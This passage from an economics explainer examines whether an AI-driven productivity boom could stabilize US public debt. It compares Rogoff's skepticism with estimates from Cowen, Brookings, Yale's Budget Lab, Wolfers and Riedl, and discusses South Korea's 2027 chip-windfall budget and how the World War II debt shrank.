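These cases assume that other spending grows as fast as GDP. If Congress instead held that spending to its pre-boom growth rate, the debt ratio would stop rising even after both setbacks, but in the fifteenth year at about 121% rather than in the eighth year at near 105%.

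### Debt trouble as a political problem

Whether Congress could hold back for 15 years is a political question, and Rogoff thinks public debt always comes down to politics. He told Patel that many countries have got into trouble even when their growth rates exceeded their interest rates, because fiscal policy "isn't mechanical. It's political." In his view, countries have defaulted or had high inflation because of political pressure, never because they literally could not pay or could not find someone who knew what to do. In the April column, he writes that rich countries could already have managed their finances better if their leaders had found it expedient.

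Rogoff told the Oliver Wyman Forum that most politicians in Washington believe they can't win an election without running big deficits. He traces the habit of running deficits to the old belief that interest rates would stay low permanently, not to hopes for AI or fast growth.

This is a good objection to judging debt only by growth minus interest, but it is hard to test because Rogoff named no countries when he made the point to Patel. If debt trouble comes from politics, a boom could also make the politics easier. In the hopeful case, Congress can stabilize the debt without raising a tax rate or cutting a program, just by letting spending grow more slowly than the economy. That should be easier when incomes are rising quickly.

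Rogoff concedes that a big, quick productivity boost "can solve problems", and the example suggests how big it would have to be. With a primary deficit of 4.5% of GDP and an average interest rate of 3.5%, nominal growth would have to be about 8.4% a year, instead of 6.7%, to hold the debt ratio steady at 100%. With 2% inflation, that means real growth of more than 6%.

### South Korea's chip windfall

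South Korea is a current test case because AI has already raised its tax revenue. Demand for AI chips has sharply increased profits at Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. In September 2026 the government projected that national tax revenue would rise by 49.8% in 2027, to 584.4 trillion won, as Choi reported in *Korea plans record W821tr budget on chip tax windfall* (2026). Park reported in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026) that the government expects corporate tax receipts to more than double, from 101.3 trillion won to 216.7 trillion, and to exceed income tax receipts for the first time since 2012.

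These figures count against a strong reading of Rogoff's argument about revenue. The gains went largely to capital, yet the government is collecting a great deal of tax on them. But corporate tax is volatile. Park notes that receipts fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, when the chip market slumped, while income tax receipts were much steadier.

Rogoff spoke about the AI windfall at the Bank of Korea in Seoul on November 12. Im reported in *Korea's AI windfall comes with risks* (2026) that he called South Korea "almost like a suburb of Silicon Valley" and said it was much better off for that. But he added that a favorable starting position "is going to make the demands very big". He was 100% certain that the AI boom would end in a huge crash but could not say when, 배 reported in *로고프 "AI 열풍 붕괴 100% 확신, 한국도 타격"⋯확장재정에 경고* (2026). 김 quoted him in *AI 거품 꺼지면 한국 고통스러울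 것…언제일진 몰라* (2026) as saying that prices might triple again first. He advised against raising spending every time conditions improve, because countries with relatively low public debt cope better with a crash.

The government was already fighting the main opposition party over its plan to put 162.3 trillion won into a new Future Fund for new industries and regional development. The opposition wanted to repay government debt instead, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Under a deal reached on December 2, the fund went ahead, but the government can adjust only 20% of its spending without parliament's approval, down from 30%, and may use any of the fund's surplus to redeem bonds. The fund is expected to start with 201.5 trillion won, more than the government first proposed, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected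 to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

South Korea's budget grew by 13.3% to 825 trillion won. Parliament added 4.1 trillion won to the government's proposal, its largest net increase ever, according to Lee's *Korea passes record W825tr budget as chip boom lifts tax revenue* (2026). Total spending rose by about 97 trillion won, a little under half of the extra revenue the government had projected in September. The parties also agreed to cut net bond issuance by 17.5 trillion won instead of the planned 12.5 trillion, as 东方财富网 reported in *芯片热潮带来税收红利！韩国正敲定一项史上最大规模年度预算* (2026). This cut equals less than a tenth of the extra revenue.

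South Korea neither spent the whole windfall nor used much of it to reduce borrowing. Under the September plan, 45.4 trillion won from the Future Fund would go to young people, new industries, regions and education, and the government would keep much of the rest in reserve. Lee Tae-suk of the Korea Development Institute, a state research body, said the fund could protect long-term investments from swings in tax revenue, but warned that it could also give policymakers too much discretion over the money.

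Most of the differences between the United States and South Korea make the US position harder. The South Korean government expects its debt to stay below 50% of GDP through 2030, about half the US ratio, so it could absorb a mistake that the US government could not. Its windfall also comes mainly from chip sales to companies building data centers, and it collects tax on those sales during construction. The US government has to wait for many US companies to earn back what they spent, and meanwhile they can deduct much of the cost.

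The United States may be better placed than South Korea in one respect. Bessent is counting on higher productivity across the whole economy, which would last longer than a boom in a single export industry. According to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026), South Korea's extra revenue could disappear from 2029, yet Choi reports that the government plans to raise annual spending above 1,000 trillion won in 2030.

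## What other economists say about growing out of the debt

Few economists seem to have answered Rogoff by name on AI and the debt. Justin Wolfers is arguing with Bessent, and Jessica Riedl is arguing with Elon Musk. The modelers at Brookings and Yale take up the question independently.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gives the clearest direct reply to Rogoff in Conversations with Tyler's *Kenneth Rogoff on Monetary Moves, Fiscal Gambits, and Classical Chess* (2025). Cowen asked what would have to happen for the United States to avoid any major adjustment. Rogoff said AI was the most likely way, if it worked far better than anyone imagined and people accepted living on government transfers while income from robots paid for everything. When Rogoff later said that AI will raise the interest rate, Cowen replied that it will raise productivity too.

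The reply is short but good, because existing debt becomes no harder to carry if interest rates and growth rise together. Rogoff agreed about productivity and explained why rates could stay high when machines replace workers, but he did not explain why rates would rise by more than growth.

### The Brookings estimate

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, quantify nearly all of Rogoff's objections in a single model. Harris and Overcash work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Mehrotra at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The model follows the federal budget for ten years after AI raises productivity. Faster growth enlarges the tax base but also raises interest rates. The model also includes effects specific to AI: people live longer, some leave the labor force, income shifts from wages to profits,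 and an arms race raises defense spending. They run it for a traditional productivity boom, one that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly improves health, and all three combined.

The traditional boom, a once-in-a-generation shock, cuts the deficit to about 2% of GDP by 2036, which is better than Bessent's target. The improvement is about 5% of GDP, so without AI the deficit would apparently have grown from today's 6% to about 7%. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives the dollar figure in the title. The effects peculiar to AI then take back between half and two-thirds of the gain, according to Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way...*

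Some of these effects are surprisingly small. Bove reports that interest costs rise by about $60 billion by 2036. A one-point rise in the average interest rate costs $320 billion a year, so $60 billion, if it is a yearly figure, implies a rise of less than 0.2 points. By contrast, the natural rate rises by more than a point in Rachel's AI scenario. The arms race adds over $350 billion to defense spending, but spread over a decade that is about 0.1% of GDP a year, a tenth of the increase in the worked example.

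The most disruptive case also has 3 million more people of retirement age and 6 million fewer workers. The government spends $42,400 a year on each retiree, according to Fortune (2026), so the extra retirees would cost about $130 billion a year. Interest, defense and retirees together explain perhaps $225 billion of a yearly loss of more than $1 trillion. Most of the rest presumably comes from the labor market and the tax base. The Brookings results therefore support Rogoff's doubts about revenue and social spending much more than his doubts about interest rates and defense. If interest rates rose by a full percentage point, the yearly loss would grow by at least $260 billion.

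Harris and colleagues state their results as deficits, which range from about 4.5% to 5.3% of GDP in 2036 after the offsets. To see what this means for the debt ratio, suppose the ratio is 110% by then. A deficit of 4.2% of GDP would keep it steady if nominal growth were 4% a year, as would a deficit of 5.2% if growth were 5%. So even the combined scenario could come close to stopping the rise in the debt ratio for as long as the boom lasted. Their conclusion that AI is "unlikely to close the gap" is reasonable for the deficit, but a little too pessimistic if the aim is only to stop the debt ratio rising.

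Harris and colleagues find that GDP growth affects deficits far more than any of their other variables, so the size of the boom matters more than any of the offsets. In an earlier paper, *The fiscal frontier*, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2024) modelled effects of AI on the 2044 deficit ranging from an increase of 1% of GDP to a cut of 1.5%. The traditional boom in the new paper reduces the deficit by more than three times that largest cut.

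A commentator in the Washington Examiner is even more pessimistic, describing a scenario in which productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 2.7% and the deficit is 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%. The real interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, so part of the increase in the deficit comes from health care, where higher incomes elsewhere in the economy push up both prices and demand. Even in this scenario, the boom wouldn't make the debt ratio rise faster, because the extra growth would lower a ratio of 100% by about 0.8 points a year, slightly more than the larger deficit would add.

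### From 2.5% growth to 6%

Cowen is optimistic about the debt even though he expects AI to raise growth only modestly. In a talk, he forecast that AI would raise US growth from 2% to 2.5% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He expects government, health care, universities and nonprofits, which he puts at 40% to 50% of GDP, to adapt slowly. In Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, the interviewer objected that AI agents would eventually remove the human bottleneck from work such as call centers. Cowen agreed about call centers but said they are a small part of the economy. He thinks the extra half a percentage point of growth is enough for the debt to converge to "a manageable level".

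Cowen had earlier praised a calculation that supports this, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026). The economists Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron found that half a point of extra growth would stabilize the debt ratio near 124%, when it would otherwise reach 172% by 2055. Contrary to Rogoff, they also argue that faster growth would lower interest rates, because it brings in more revenue to back each bond, which makes bonds more valuable and reduces their yields. A tenth of a point of extra growth would lower nominal yields by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced it in. That seems a lot to expect, and it could happen only if doubts about the government's finances account for a good part of today's yields.

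In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) start from CBO's projection that the debt ratio will climb from 101% in 2026 to 175% three decades later. They then add half a percentage point to annual growth in the business sector's total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more labor and capital don't explain. After 30 years, GDP is 16% larger than CBO projects and the debt ratio is 39 points lower, at about 136%, so the faster growth prevents roughly half of the projected rise.

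Interest rates in this calculation rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If they didn't rise, the debt ratio would be another 12 points lower, at 124%. Lustig, Kung and Paron give the same figure, so interest rates may account for most of the difference between the two results.

Whether Congress lets spending lag behind GDP matters more than twice as much as the interest rates Rogoff and Cowen argued about. Of the 39 points, 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, and only 2 come from extra revenue. Spending lags because Social Security increases for people who have already retired follow prices rather than wages, and because the projection assumes that defense and other annually approved spending will fall behind the economy for years.

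Dynan and colleagues suspect the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". Revenue and most spending outside defense, Social Security and the big health programs have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and defense spending has shown none for three decades. Voters might well see a shrinking safety net or a widening gap between retirees and workers as a change of policy, and ask Congress to reverse it.

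Applying the debt formula to Cowen's forecast leads to the same conclusion. With 2% inflation, his 2.5% real growth becomes 4.5% nominal growth. If the average interest rate is 3.5% and the primary deficit stays at 3% of GDP, the debt ratio eventually levels off, but at about 313% of GDP. If the primary deficit falls to 1.2%, it levels off at about 125%. Cowen is therefore right about the debt only if spending grows much more slowly than GDP, which would require Congress to behave differently than it has for 60 years.

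Natasha Sarin, president of the Budget Lab at Yale, a research center on federal policy, gave a higher figure on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, saying that bending the debt curve would take GDP growth "in the fours". Patterson, the host, had just calculated that with debt about equal to GDP, a primary deficit of 2.6% of GDP and a real interest rate of 1.4%, real growth would have to be about 4% to hold the debt-to-GDP ratio flat. Sarin said economists consider it a moderate scenario for AI to bring productivity growth of about 2.5% a year over the next decade, similar to the years after the internet arrived.

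In the Budget Lab's best case, productivity grows at 2.5% without mass unemployment and the debt ratio levels off, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). That result depends on holding federal spending steady. If many people lose their jobs and the government supports them, the ratio reaches 108% or 112% in 2035, still below the 118% that Axios gives for a scenario without AI. Martha Gimbel, the lab's executive director, told Fortune that AI is unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree".

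Sarin doubts the best case because of jobs and taxes. The forecasts of very fast productivity growth also include the loss of about 10 million jobs over a decade. Sarin thinks the tax system may speed up the losses, because a company owes payroll tax on a worker and nothing comparable on an AI agent. Sarin would raise the corporate tax rate to as much as 28% for the largest and most profitable companies and leave it at 21% for the other 98%. But much of the new revenue would have to support displaced workers, leaving less to reduce the deficit. The job losses are still a forecast, and Sarin's colleagues have so far found no difference between hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI and hiring in the rest.

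Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, puts the required growth at 6% a year after inflation. That number could come from either of two calculations. The first divides a deficit of about 6% of GDP by a debt of about 100%. But that deficit includes nominal interest, so the result is a nominal growth rate, equal to about 4% after inflation, which is also Patterson and Sarin's figure. The second uses the rate on new long-term bonds. In August 2026 Krugman put the 30-year rate at 5.3%, or about 3.3% after inflation. Adding a primary deficit of 2.6% gives required real growth of about 5.9%. By this calculation, 6% is reasonable for the distant future, if long rates stay where they are and the Treasury has replaced all its old low-interest debt, but too high for the next decade.

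In *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, Riedl (2026) sets a much harder target, a balanced budget, which would take productivity growth of about 5.5% a year, up from 1.5%. With growth that fast, a balanced budget would cut a debt ratio of 100% by about 7 points a year, far more than sustainability requires.

Riedl's calculation for a smaller boom is more useful. Before added costs, the boom improves the 2036 budget by perhaps a little over $1 trillion, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue and the rest from savings on government staff. Support for displaced workers and higher interest rates offset perhaps half of that. The 0.4-point rise in rates alone costs $240 billion. After some interest savings from the smaller deficits, the net gain is about $600 billion. This reduces the projected deficit from $4.4 trillion, or 9% of GDP, to nearly 8% of GDP, which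 is still too large to hold the debt ratio steady. Riedl's starting point is worse than the Brookings one because it assumes that current policies continue.

| Who | Goal | Real growth needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | Debt ratio settles, at a higher level than today's | 2.5% | Spending falls behind GDP for decades |
| Patterson and Sarin | Debt ratio stays flat for the next decade | About 4% | Primary deficit of 2.6%, real interest rate of 1.4% |
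| Wolfers | Sustainable debt | About 6% | Today's debt and deficit |
| Riedl | Balanced budget | About 5.5% in productivity alone | Today's policies continue |

Most forecasters expect growth nearer the top of this table than the bottom. Wolfers says economists would be thrilled to see growth rise from 2% to 3%, and he offers to bet a million dollars at even money that it won't average 6% over the next decade. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a point to GDP growth by 2030, which is below even Cowen's figure. Money and Banking describes a survey in which economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% probability, but the survey closed in February 2026, and AI has moved quickly since.

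Riedl points out that the productivity boom most likely to balance the budget is also most likely to create demand for a universal basic income, which could cost more than $1 trillion a year. Greg Mankiw, a Harvard economist, unambiguously prefers growth to every other way out of debt, but says in EconoFact's *EFChats Transcript On Debt Fiscal Crises and AI* (2025) that it is probably not prudent to assume it will come.

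### How the war debt shrank

The US debt ratio has fallen from a level this high before, from 106% in 1946 to 23% in 1974. Krugman often says that the country never paid off its debt from the Second World War. It owed about as many dollars when John F. Kennedy was elected as when Japan surrendered, but the economy had outgrown the debt. Rogoff disputes this kind of account in a Project Syndicate column from late 2023, citing Julien Acalin and Laurence Ball of Johns Hopkins University.

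Acalin and Ball (2023), in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, recalculate the debt year by year, keeping economic growth as it was but removing three other things that helped shrink the debt. First, they set the primary budget balance to zero, though the government actually ran surpluses averaging 1.1% of GDP from 1947 to 1974. Second, they remove the effect of the Federal Reserve's wartime cap on bond yields, which lasted until 1951 and held 30-year bonds at 2.5%. For bonds from those years, they substitute real interest rates like those investors received later in the 1950s. Third, they correct the rates on later bonds for inflation that investors had not expected.

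In this counterfactual, the debt ratio falls only to 74% by 1974. It rises again from 1980, and in 2022 it is 84%, just 22 points below its level in 1946.

The fact Krugman cites about the debt's size in dollars is more consistent with these results than it seems. Interest-bearing debt stays the same size only if a primary surplus covers the interest, so taxpayers were paying for the war debt even though they never repaid the principal.

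Rogoff's summary is also incomplete. He attributes the whole difference between 74% and 23% to interest-rate controls and bursts of inflation, and leaves out the surpluses. That is odd, because the surpluses help his case. Congress chose to run them, and Rogoff complains that it no longer makes such choices.

Jonathan Payne of Princeton University questions how reliable the 74% estimate is. In comments on the paper at a conference of Sweden's central bank, Payne (2024) argues that bond yields from the 1950s are a weak guide to what investors would have demanded in the 1940s, when the government's finances were very different. Larger deficits would also have changed GDP, inflation and interest rates, and estimating those effects requires a fuller model. But Payne is sympathetic to the paper's account, and thinks the calculation gives only a lower bound on how much policy held interest rates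 down. Acalin and Ball also expect that a fuller model would make the counterfactual debt higher.

Growth alone took about 32 percentage points off the debt ratio in 28 years, or a little over one point a year, with a balanced primary budget. Today's primary deficit of 2.6% of GDP adds more than twice that each year. To offset it, growth would have to exceed the interest rate by about twice as much as it would have in the postwar decades without the help of policy. This history supports Rogoff's view, though it doesn't rule out that AI will do more to reduce the debt ratio than the postwar boom did.

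Inflation may help again, at bondholders' expense. Rogoff said on Conversations with Tyler that he expects another big burst within five to seven years, totaling 20% or 25% more than the central bank's target would allow. That would cut a debt ratio of 100% by at most 17 to 20 percentage points, and by less once the Treasury refinanced at higher rates. He doubts investors would be forgiving a second time.

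### What productivity figures can show so far

US productivity has grown by an average of about 1.8% a year over the last decade, according to Sarin in September 2026. Wolfers thinks there is a good case both that AI is transforming the economy and that the effect has yet to appear in the statistics. The data are so noisy that a boom is hard to see. In 1987 Robert Solow complained that the effect of computers was also missing from the statistics, and computers took about twenty years to produce general gains.

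Some estimates are already higher. A June 2026 study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, which Pringle cites, put the productivity growth attributable to AI in 2026 at 1.8%. Since forecasts for total GDP growth that year were between 2% and 2.6%, this would leave very little growth from other sources. The researchers inferred the figure from revenues and employment, but higher prices can also raise revenue. GDP is also an unreliable guide to AI's effect on productivity for now, because building data centers adds to GDP before AI makes anyone more productive.

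Even if a boom came, it might not last. Fortune (2025) describes work by economists including Martin Baily and David Byrne, who give the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. After that, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. They think generative AI has features of the electric dynamo and the microscope, whose effects lasted longer, though they see a wide range of plausible outcomes. Bernstein is warier, and told Krugman that the internet's boost to productivity eventually went away. A permanently higher level of output would help with the debt, but only to a limited extent. If growth ran half a percentage point faster for ten years and then returned to normal, GDP would stay about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been, while an aging population would keep raising spending.

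Settling the argument with Cowen will take many years of data. If productivity growth strays from its trend by about one percentage point in a typical year, a four-year average is still uncertain by half a point, the full size of Cowen's boom. A half-point rise would take about 16 years to stand out clearly. A rise of two points, which is roughly what the debt ratio needs if the primary deficit stays where it is, should be visible within two or three years. If no such rise has appeared by 2030, that will be strong evidence against counting on growth alone this decade, but hardly any evidence against Cowen.
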